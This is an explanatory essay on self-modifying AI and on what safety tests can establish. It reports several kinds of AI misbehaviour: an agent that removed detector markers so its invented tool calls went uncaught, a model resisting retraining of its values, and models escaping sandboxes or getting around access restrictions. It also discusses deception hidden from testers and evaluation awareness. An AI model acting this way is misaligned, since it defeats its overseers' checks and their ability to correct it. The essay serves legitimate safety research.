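Errors of knowledge behave differently because the agent still chooses perfectly given its own goals and beliefs. It never installs a successor it judges to be worse than itself, so self-modification adds nothing to the original error. If its utility function is off by at most ε at every step, it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 1,000. Wrong beliefs can cause a larger loss, up to 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65 with the same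 numbers, but this limit doesn't grow over time either. The limit for an impatient agent depends on its discount factor and the correct one, not on the step.

The result is less comforting than it sounds because it requires the utility function to be nearly right in every possible situation. The smile-maximiser's utility function was nearly right in the situations its testers saw but disastrously wrong elsewhere, so its ε would be enormous, and goal preservation would keep the disastrous goal in place.

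The exponential result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that its utility function doesn't penalise modifications, and that no human steps in to correct it. Errors in a real system might be random instead of lining up in the worst possible way, and Tětek and colleagues suggest studying that case next. The result also matters only if we care about the distant future more than the agent does. If the discounting reflected what we wanted, a collapse at step 45 would matter little. But designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computing power, and in that case they would care a great deal about the collapse.

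### Trusting a successor that is smarter than you

The agents discussed so far could predict what a rewritten version of themselves would do. In his talk *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky explains why this is hard if the new version is meant to be smarter. A program that plays noughts and crosses could check a successor's reply to every possible move, but only if the successor is simple enough to simulate completely, and then it can't really be an improvement. In chess, we can be confident that a modern program will beat a human without knowing its moves. If we could predict every move, we could play just as well ourselves. An agent that builds a better version of itself needs the same kind of general confidence that the new version will pursue the old goal.

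Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that get this confidence from mathematical proof. They called an agent's design "tiling" if the agent approves building very similar agents with the same goals, which can then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Yudkowsky demands proof because small risks build up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the agent's goal, the chance of ruin over 1,000 rewrites would be about 63%. Testing the new code on sample problems can easily leave a 0.1% risk in each rewrite. A rewrite proven to preserve the goal adds no risk, as long as the proof's axioms are true.

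The obvious design runs into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ, and □φ is the statement, written inside T, that T proves φ. The theorem is:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ. This is surprising because we'd expect anyone who trusts T to accept that statement for every φ.

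The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". (Gödel's methods allow such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.)

1. If T proves S, it can also confirm that it has proved S. Together these give a proof of φ.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
3. Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves S, then φ".
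4. That statement is equivalent to S, so T has proved S, and by step 1 it proves φ.

Suppose an agent performs an action only if T proves that the action achieves the agent's goal, G. The agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't foresee which actions the successor will choose, but it knows that the successor will perform an action b only if □(b → G), meaning that T proves b achieves G. To trust the successor, the agent has to infer b → G from □(b → G). By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only for actions that T can already prove achieve G. The agent would need a separate proof for each action its successor might take, which is the move-by-move checking it was trying to avoid. The design fails even though the agent relies on the same reasoning for its own actions.

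It doesn't help to add to T the axiom that everything T proves is true, because Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged system. If that system proved that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and the agent would approve any successor. The agent could instead accept a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. But each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds in simple settings, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

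Critics pointed out that no real AI works like this. Yudkowsky agreed, calling the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared the situation to chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, 47 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion. Yudkowsky argued that someone who couldn't solve even the unlimited version would be confused about the problem itself. One commenter replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any single one would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a precise model at least lets people state exactly what it fails to do.

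The critics seem right about this particular obstacle. Current language models don't prove theorems about their successors before acting, and the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, a point *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. The paper also sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. But the broader problem doesn't depend on proofs. An agent that reasons with probabilities still has to decide how far to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, and if it is slightly too trusting each time, the errors may build up.

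### Whether a capable AI would want a successor

Omohundro's drives can conflict. Self-improvement helps an AI achieve its goal only if the improved version keeps that goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because they would face the same alignment problem with their successors that humans face with AI.

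One of his examples starts with an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips, but which learned to value bending metal into paper clips. If it trains a successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient than bending and learn to value casting instead. The developers would see this as an improvement, but it would be a disaster for the first AI, because the successor would use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend. The first AI could copy the reward function exactly, but its own goal is spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret, so it doesn't know how to pass that goal on.

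Making exact copies might not help either. If the AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, every copy is a competitor. Salib accepts that running the same AI on faster hardware would be less risky, though he thinks a large change in speed could still give it new priorities.

He then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that recognises the risk before it can align the improved version will stop and wait, but it never needs to stop if it learns alignment first. He expects recognising the risk to come first, then self-improvement, then alignment, because each seems to require most of what the one before it requires. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

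Salib's argument gives good reason to doubt that having a goal automatically leads an AI to improve itself, but it is weaker as a forecast. As Salib acknowledges, humans can go on improving AI whatever the AI prefers. An AI also has less to lose by building a successor that might not share its goals if it expects its developers to replace it next year with a system just as foreign to them. Salib answers a related worry about arms races by claiming that AIs could cooperate to hold back more easily than humans can, but this would require a lot of cooperation among systems with different goals. His argument is strongest for retraining, because an agent that improves only its tools and the software around its model, without changing the weights, puts its goals at much less risk.

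### The abilities each result needs

Most of these predictions apply only to a system with particular abilities, so a weaker system would behave differently whether or not it was safe.

| Prediction | What the system must be able to do | What we would see without that ability |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes the code that suspends it | Find the code, understand its purpose and edit it | The code works in every test |
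| It makes its goal trivially easy (hedonistic) | Discover that it can change how it will score the future | It does the task, because that is the only way it knows to score |
| It refuses to change its goal (realistic) | Predict how its changed self would act, and judge this by its present goal | It accepts or refuses changes without regard to their effect on its goal |
| Its alignment decays exponentially | Choose its own successors over many steps | Too few rewrites for the decay to show |
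| It cannot prove that its successor is trustworthy | Reason about a successor too complex to simulate | It checks a simple successor completely and finds no problem |
| It declines to improve itself | Recognise that a successor might have different goals | It improves itself whenever it can |

Tests of Salib's prediction on weak systems would be especially easy to misread. A weak system that readily rewrites itself gives no evidence that a stronger one would, because the weak one may not have noticed the risk. Tests of goal preservation have the same problem. A weak system may let its developers change its goal only because it hasn't worked out what the change will do.

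To damage itself out of ignorance, an agent needs only access to its own code and a reason to edit it, such as a bug it is trying to fix. Weak systems can already have both, so experimenters should be able to observe this failure before failures that require foresight.

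## What experiments with self-modifying systems have shown

The first experiments studied agents that damage themselves out of ignorance. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built small grid worlds that an agent moves through one cell at a time. They had very powerful future systems in mind, but argued that simple worlds could serve as a minimal check, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in one of them is unlikely to behave safely anywhere more complicated.

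### Whisky and gold

In the whisky and gold world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the round, and loses 1 point for every step. A round lasts at most 100 steps. Drinking a flask of whisky earns another 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9. The exploration rate is the chance that an agent takes a random action instead of the one it considers best. Learning agents need some random actions to discover what works, but at 0.9 the agent acts mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold, so the best plan is to walk around the flask.

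Leike and colleagues tested two versions of Rainbow, an algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action. The two versions adjust their estimates towards different targets.

- **Q-learning:** r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the agent's new situation, and Q is its current estimate of an action's value. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action next, while Sarsa uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random.

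Suppose a sober agent needs 6 steps to reach the gold and a drunk one needs 40. Ignoring the discount, staying sober is worth 50 − 6 = 44. Q-learning calculates the value of drinking as if the agent will still walk straight to the gold afterward, which gives 50 + 5 − 6 = 49. The agent actually gets 50 + 5 − 40 = 15, and Sarsa's estimate falls to about that level because it includes the random steps. In the experiment, the Q-learning agent drank the whisky and scored lower, while the Sarsa agent learned to avoid it.

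The failure also depended on how many steps of real rewards Rainbow used at a time in its estimates. With three steps, the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues reduced this to one step to get a clean comparison. They left out A2C, the other algorithm in their study, because it has no such exploration rate for the whisky to change.

The Q-learning version makes the same mistake as the theory's ignorant agent, which predicts that changing itself won't affect how it acts. The Sarsa version avoids the mistake because it has been drunk many times and received poor rewards, not because it predicts what a drunk version of itself would do. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps, or at least 10,000 rounds, and every round started with a sober agent. An agent that could never sober up would not have had this chance to learn.

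The test also doesn't change the agent's goal. Whisky makes the agent clumsy, but it still aims for the gold, as its designers intend. An agent has an incentive to overcome a problem like this because doing so brings more reward, as Leike and colleagues point out, but it has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward.

Whether this counts as self-modification depends partly on how the test is described. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a version of the test on a smaller grid in which the whisky leaves the agent's exploration rate unchanged, and the environment instead replaces 90% of the agent's chosen actions with random ones. The agent moves erratically in much the same way as in the original test, although nothing inside it has changed.

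Researchers now give the same puzzle to language models, which could in principle work out the effect of the whisky before drinking it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prevents this by calling the flask an "item" worth 5 points and not mentioning random actions, so the agent has to learn from experience, as Rainbow did. We need systems with access to their own code to see what an agent does when it can read about itself in advance.

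### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with testing, because in practice nobody can prove that a typical change to an AI system is an improvement. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and software that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps.

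1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with 10 and going on to more if it does well.
4. The new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

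After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some improvements were simple, such as an editing tool that could replace a few words instead of a whole file. Others changed how the agent worked. For example, it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

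The improvements also worked with a different language model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's software and 59.5% with the improved software. They also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. Progress soon levelled off, which suggests that self-modification itself contributed to the gains.

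The fourth step guards against the simplest kind of self-damage, in which an agent breaks its own editing tool and can't repair itself. Without the archive, a single bad edit could end the process. The archive also lets the system keep agents that are worse than their parents, and the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in performance. A realistic agent in the theory would never install a successor it expected to do worse, but in this system no single agent decides which successors survive.

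The agents could not change the language model's weights or the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive, so whatever goals the model had were in a part of the system that stayed the same. On Salib's argument, this should be the safer kind of self-improvement, but it also means that the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would preserve its goals.

### The agent that removed the markers

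Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a different objective, which was to evolve an agent that didn't falsely report using tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made such false reports when it had a very long text to work with. In one log, it wrote a command to run some tests, followed by results in which every test passed, although it had run nothing.

To measure progress, the researchers placed markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for inventing no tool calls and one for using real tools throughout. They hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

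After 150 rounds, one agent had a perfect score of 2.0, only two modifications away from the original. It had removed the markers the detector looked for, so the detector had nothing to find, although the model could still invent tool calls. Another agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented tool use from its output. Zhang and colleagues call the first result "objective hacking" and report that it was more common when agents could see the checking code.

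It is hard to say whether the model meant to cheat. The edit looks like ordinary tidying, since it replaces three text markers with one structured record, and a comment in the code describes it that way. But the edit disabled the detector and got a high score, and the system favours high-scoring agents as parents whatever the reason for their edits.

In the earlier example of an AI that deletes the code meant to suspend it, the AI first had to understand what the code was for. Here an agent disabled a safety check without any sign of such understanding. Weak systems can therefore cause the same kind of harm earlier than the theory implies, at least when something outside the agent rewards it.

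The researchers caught the problem because they could read a short edit and knew what the markers were for. It would have been harder to catch after thousands of edits, or if the markers had been one of many checks that nobody remembered in detail.

Later systems let agents change more. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also modify the procedure that produces their next modification. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task instead of between rounds of testing. To protect the tests, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) relies on instructing each new agent not to modify them or the code that evaluates it, but a similar instruction did not protect the markers.

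### Harm as a by-product of learning

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a clear objective that an agent could satisfy in the wrong way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents also become less safe when they improve at ordinary work and nobody is measuring safety. They examined four things such an agent can change: its model weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the order of steps it follows).

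In the memory experiment, a coding agent summarised useful strategies from three rounds of software tasks. It then received requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies. In the workflow experiment, a program searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems, and the resulting workflow also received requests for harmful code. Both experiments also tested the effect of adding a short instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision.

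| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and had a model combine them into the best one. The model tended to prefer detailed answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful. In one case, it chose an answer that communicated with an attacker's server instead of one that only printed a simulation.

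An agent could also learn the wrong lesson about its job from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of a customer-service agent dealing with users, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have had no warning, because the agent had not yet formed the habit and so had nothing to conceal.

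Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. In one method, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, even when the data contained nothing harmful. In the two models they followed for 200 training steps, safety declined during the training. Additional safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

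This decline looks like the decay that Tětek and colleagues predicted, but the cause is different. In their model, an agent chooses its successors, each time accepting a small loss by its own standard. The self-training models became less safe as a side effect of training on coding problems, without weighing safety against anything.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent had a chance to write a tool for a harmless job and then had to do a similar job where security mattered. For example, it might write a program to unpack files and then use it on a file designed to overwrite something important. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But this rate doesn't isolate the risk of reusing tools, because an agent that wrote new code for every job might also write insecure code. A test in which agents had to spot malicious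 code hidden in public software projects has a similar limitation. The best model refused only 7.28% of the projects, but agents that don't modify themselves could also miss malicious code.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates these causes more clearly. They gave a personal assistant access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. One copy of the assistant could update its instructions, memory or skills while it did everyday tasks, and another copy could not. They then stopped all updates and compared the two copies on tasks where a habit from the everyday tasks might do harm. For instance, combining medical and insurance records is useful before a doctor's appointment but may breach the user's privacy when an employer asks for information.

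The self-updating assistants usually completed more tasks, but in every setting they made unsafe choices that their unchanged copies didn't make. This is good evidence that the updates caused the failures, but weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because Das and colleagues searched for them. They kept only safety tests that the unchanged copy had passed, then revised the tasks up to five times to find cases where the updated copy failed. They also relied on language models to judge safety and cause.

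*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes another version of the same problem, in which an agent succeeds at a task by unsafe means and saves the method as a reusable skill. An agent can fail in all of these ways just by keeping what worked and reusing it where it isn't appropriate, without thinking about its own goals.

### Editing its own instructions

Some experiments come closer to letting an agent deliberately choose what it will become. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, hold test conversations with a version of itself that used the draft, and then adopt the draft or declare that it had finished.

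The model in this setup has much in common with the realistic agent in the theory. It can find out how its changed self would behave, and its present version decides whether to make the change. Stroganov ran each model nine times, with instructions that ranged from improving itself to doing whatever it liked.

The models differed most in when they stopped. Both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one run out of nine. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue far past the usual limit of 20 rounds, and the model was still elaborating its prompt after 101. These results only weakly support Salib's prediction that a capable AI would hold back from improving itself. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped because it saw no evidence of a problem to fix, and said that carrying on would be "dishonest", whereas the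 AI Salib describes would stop to avoid creating a successor that might have different goals.

The values that the models wrote into their prompts, such as honesty and curiosity, remained stable over more than 100 changes. This is limited evidence that self-modifying systems keep their values, because the underlying model never changed and the same trained tendencies shaped every new draft. The study also didn't test the situation where the theory predicts resistance, which is when a model is offered a reason to give up a value. Stroganov notes that the study measures the content of the prompts and not the models' behavior. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) instead holds an agent's values fixed to see how they affect what it builds, so it can't show whether the agent would have kept them.

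### Models that help to build their successors

Zhang and colleagues mention that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own language model, but they didn't try this because training one takes too much computing power. AI developers have that computing power, and they use current models to write code for the next ones. Anthropic describes this in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

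This is self-modification in the broad sense, because one model's work helps shape its successor. Tětek and colleagues likewise count influencing a future AI's development as an indirect way for a system to modify itself. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, this process also changes the weights.

However, people at the company supervise the work, and outsiders have to rely on the company's description of it. Measures of how much a model contributes also don't show whether it preserves its goals. A model could write nearly all the code for its successor without influencing the successor's goals, if people choose the training data and the reward, or it could write very little code but change the part that determines what the training rewards. To test for goal preservation, researchers would need to know whether a model's contributions favour successors that share its goals.

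### Resisting a change of values

In a 2024 experiment, a model sometimes acted to avoid having its values retrained. This model was much closer to the theory's realistic agent because it predicted what training would do to it.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is not convinced that this is the behaviour people fear. According to podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of their conversation, Shah thinks the model was trying to preserve the values it got from training, which is arguably what its developers had trained it to do. He sees little resemblance to a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own.

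Shah's point is a good reason not to treat the model's values as misaligned. It is a weaker objection to the theory, because the theory predicts that an agent will protect its goals whether they are good or bad.

But his reading weakens the finding as evidence for Omohundro's general drive, which should appear without anyone training for it. If training taught the model to keep its values, the result shows that developers can produce resistance, perhaps by accident, but not that resistance would appear in a capable system whose training had never encouraged it.

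### How the cases compare with the theory

The theory's main predictions are about a system that has some model of itself, chooses how to change, and foresees how the change will affect its goals. Few of the systems above meet all three conditions.

| Case | Does it model itself? | Does it choose the change? | Does it foresee the effect on its goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisky and gold | No | It chooses to drink, without knowing the effect at first | No, and its goal stays the same |
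| Darwin Gödel Machine | It reads its own code and test results | Yes, but a fixed procedure decides what survives | No sign of this, and the model's weights stay the same |
| Self-evolving agents | Hardly | Partly, since much of the updating is automatic | No, the harm is a side effect |
| Models editing their prompts | It can talk to its changed self | Yes, including when to stop | Possibly, but nothing tested this |
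| Models helping to build successors | Unclear | Within work that people supervise | Unknown |
| Resistance to retraining | Yes, to some extent | No, it resists a change that others make | Apparently, in some cases |

Researchers have watched agents that were far from superintelligent impair their own decision-making, disable a check on their behaviour, and become less safe by learning from ordinary work. Several of these failures were easy to produce. The strong version of the argument, that nobody can observe these problems before AI is superintelligent, therefore does not hold for self-modification as a whole.

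A narrower form of the strong version could still be true. Nobody has yet observed a system that could freely redesign its successor's goals over many generations, so predictions about such a system remain untested. The closest observed case is a model resisting retraining, but that model was reacting to a change its developers proposed.

The weak version is better supported, because most of the experiments keep the model's weights fixed, and where the weights do change, the model doesn't choose the change to serve its goals. This difference could matter a great deal for solutions. Shao and colleagues raised one model's refusal rate for malicious software from 2.7% to 68.5% just by telling it to check whether a project was safe. This worked because the model had overlooked the danger and had no reason to let it through. The same instruction would do much less to restrain a system that recognized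 the danger but whose goals favored the software anyway.

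## What tests can establish when the dangerous case cannot be run

The most direct way to learn whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm if it had the chance is to give it the chance and watch. Nobody can run that test safely, because if the system took the chance, the harm would be real and perhaps permanent.

Researchers who try to make AI more capable rarely face this obstacle, because they can test directly for what they want. To improve a model's coding, they can ask it to write code, score the results, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know how a model would behave with real power, so they have to measure proxies instead. Bowkis and colleagues list honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, measurements of the network's internals, and trials of a technique on weaker, safer models. Researchers must then judge how much a good score on a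 proxy reveals about the property they care about, with no known correct answer to check that judgement against.

Outside testing of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows the contrast between testing a model's capabilities and testing its alignment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to study how much it could speed up AI research. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR stated that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment in its summary, partly because its agreement with Anthropic covered AI research and development. But there is also no comparable task for measuring what a model does with real power.

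### The safety test objection and the con man

Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* describes the testing that the safety test objection relies on. The developers keep the AI in a "box" that simulates real situations, run many trials, and release it once they are satisfied that it poses no risk. Danaher was presenting the critics' case, and his own view was more divided.

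Engineers infer from tests how most technology will behave in real use, and they are usually right to. Karnofsky gives the example of car safety in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Test crashes give a fairly good idea of real crashes, and a steering fault will probably show up on a quiet road. If testing misses a fault, the worst outcome tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall.

Yudkowsky replied to Danaher with a story about a con man. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, but the transaction would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday, you repeatedly ask this person for five-dollar bills to reassure yourself. An honest benefactor would hand them over, but so would a con man hoping to steal ten billion, so you can't learn which one you are dealing with, however many bills you collect.

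Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when clean tests should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous flaw, and that a system without the flaw always passes. Let L be the chance that a flawed system would pass every test. After a clean set of tests, the probability of a flaw is

0.1L / (0.1L + 0.9).

L is the likelihood ratio, the probability that a flawed system would produce clean tests divided by the probability that a safe one would. A value near 0 means clean tests are strong evidence of safety, and a value of 1 means they are no evidence.

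If a flaw shows up in 1% of tests, the chance of missing it 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. But if a flawed system behaves well whenever someone tests it, the chance of missing the flaw stays at 1, no matter how many tests it passes.

| Clean tests | Chance of an ordinary fault | Chance of a flaw hidden in every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 10% |
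| 1,000 | 0.0005% | 10% |

In practice, we wouldn't know which kind of flaw to expect. Suppose the 10% consists of a 7% chance of an ordinary fault and a 3% chance of a flaw that the system hides. After 300 clean tests, the total chance of a flaw is about 3.6%, nearly all of it from hidden flaws. More tests can't bring it below about 3.2%.

Even imperfect concealment can have this effect. If a system slips once in 10,000 tests, 300 clean tests lower the probability from 10% to only 9.7%, and it would take about 30,000 to lower it to 0.5%. These figures assume that the tests are independent. Three hundred versions of the same scenario would provide much less evidence.

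The safety test objection is therefore right about ordinary faults, which probably make up most software problems. The disagreement is over how much of the initial 10% to assign to concealment, and the tests can't settle that.

### Is the fear immune to evidence?

Danaher thought this reasoning had serious drawbacks. He compared it to sceptical theism, a response to the argument that God probably doesn't exist because so much suffering seems pointless. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little to assume that suffering that seems pointless really is. Bostrom's treacherous turn similarly implies that we can't assume an AI that seems safe really is, because a superior mind may have plans we don't understand.

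Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it is. Danaher asks how we then know that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson isn't already biding its time. He sees two ways to respond. One is to treat the question as absurd and conclude that the idea of a treacherous turn needs revising, since we sensibly act as if the sun will rise tomorrow even though we can't prove it. The other is to accept the reasoning and go further than Bostrom by shutting down all AI research, because we couldn't recognise a dangerous system if we had one.

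Clean test results become weaker evidence only when the thing being tested could produce the same results in order to mislead us. The sun can't do this, so predicting the next sunrise is a poor comparison. To mislead its testers, a system must be able to predict what they want to see and have a goal that deception would serve. There was little reason to suspect either in the software of a self-driving car in 2015, so the estimated probability of concealment was tiny. It is much harder to assign such a low probability to a system that can write computer programs and discuss its own training.

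Yudkowsky also accepts that evidence can come from somewhere other than behaviour. Developers could monitor a system's thought processes and keep a permanent record of them, so that they catch its first intention to hide something before it learns to hide the intention too. To see how much this could help, suppose a detector that reads a network's internal activity flags 80% of concealing systems and 5% of honest ones. (These figures are only for illustration.) If it doesn't flag a system with a 10% chance of concealment, that chance falls to

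(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

A single clean reading from the detector would be better evidence about concealment than a thousand clean behavioural tests. But running the same detector again would add little, since a system that evades it once will probably evade it again. To establish the 80% figure, researchers would also need systems they know are concealing something.

Bostrom anticipated this kind of monitoring. He wrote that a smart enough AI would realise that people might be watching its thoughts and adjust its thinking accordingly. If so, the likelihood ratio for internal evidence would also drift towards 1. How soon this would happen depends on how well a network can control its own internal activity, which researchers can study before that control becomes dangerous.

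Danaher's worry therefore applies to only some versions of the fear. It applies to anyone who dismisses good behaviour as deception, and reassuring measurements of the AI's internals as more skilful deception, without naming any result that would change their mind.

### Four difficulties, a few years on

Karnofsky gave four reasons in 2022 why an apparent success in AI safety might be misleading, and named each one after an analogy.

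The lab mice problem has eased the most. Researchers wanted to study AIs that deceive and manipulate their supervisors, but the systems of the time were too weak to be good examples. Karnofsky wasn't certain that an AI could learn to deceive its supervisors even if researchers deliberately trained it to. Models now cheat on impossible coding tasks, and at least one has acted to prevent its developers from changing its values. Karnofsky had expected this difficulty to be temporary, but he worried that once suitable systems existed, companies might copy and deploy them too quickly for anyone to learn much first.

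The Lance Armstrong problem has also grown as models have gained the abilities that make them worth studying. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, until investigators found that he had used banned drugs throughout his career and hidden it well. Suppose developers retrain a deceptive model and then see fewer cases of deception. The model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. Developers could usually ignore the last two explanations with the models of 2022, but more capable models make good results harder to interpret.

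An AI may behave differently when humans can no longer correct it. This difficulty is named after *King Lear*, in which two daughters flatter their father while he is deciding who will inherit his kingdom, then show their contempt once they have power over him. Karnofsky also mentions Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Regulators could test the cars on the road, but nobody should run the equivalent test on an AI that might take control.

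Developers can at least observe models that now work with real tools and websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact in the cases it has found so far. These cases are useful evidence about how models handle small opportunities to misbehave, and Karnofsky had much less of it in 2022. They are weaker evidence about large opportunities, because a system waiting for one with good odds would pass up the small ones. As developers give models more freedom to act, more depends on how models would handle large opportunities, which developers can't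 test.

Karnofsky called his last difficulty the first contact problem, because preparing for systems far beyond human ability might be like preparing to meet extraterrestrials. Such systems might cooperate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, or they might rearrange their own networks to mislead anyone trying to interpret them. No work since 2022 has tested this directly. The problem matters more now that AI systems are closer to that level, but it is hardly any easier to study.

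### When models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It lets researchers partly measure the Lance Armstrong problem, because the reasoning models write before acting often includes suspicions that they are being tested.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often showed awareness that their alignment was being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that it explained part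 of the improvement.

Anthropic's results from November 2026 cover more than 1,800 scenarios that the company ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a model's actions. Most tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

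| Model | Scenarios in which it did so |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 did best. However, its outputs and those of Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

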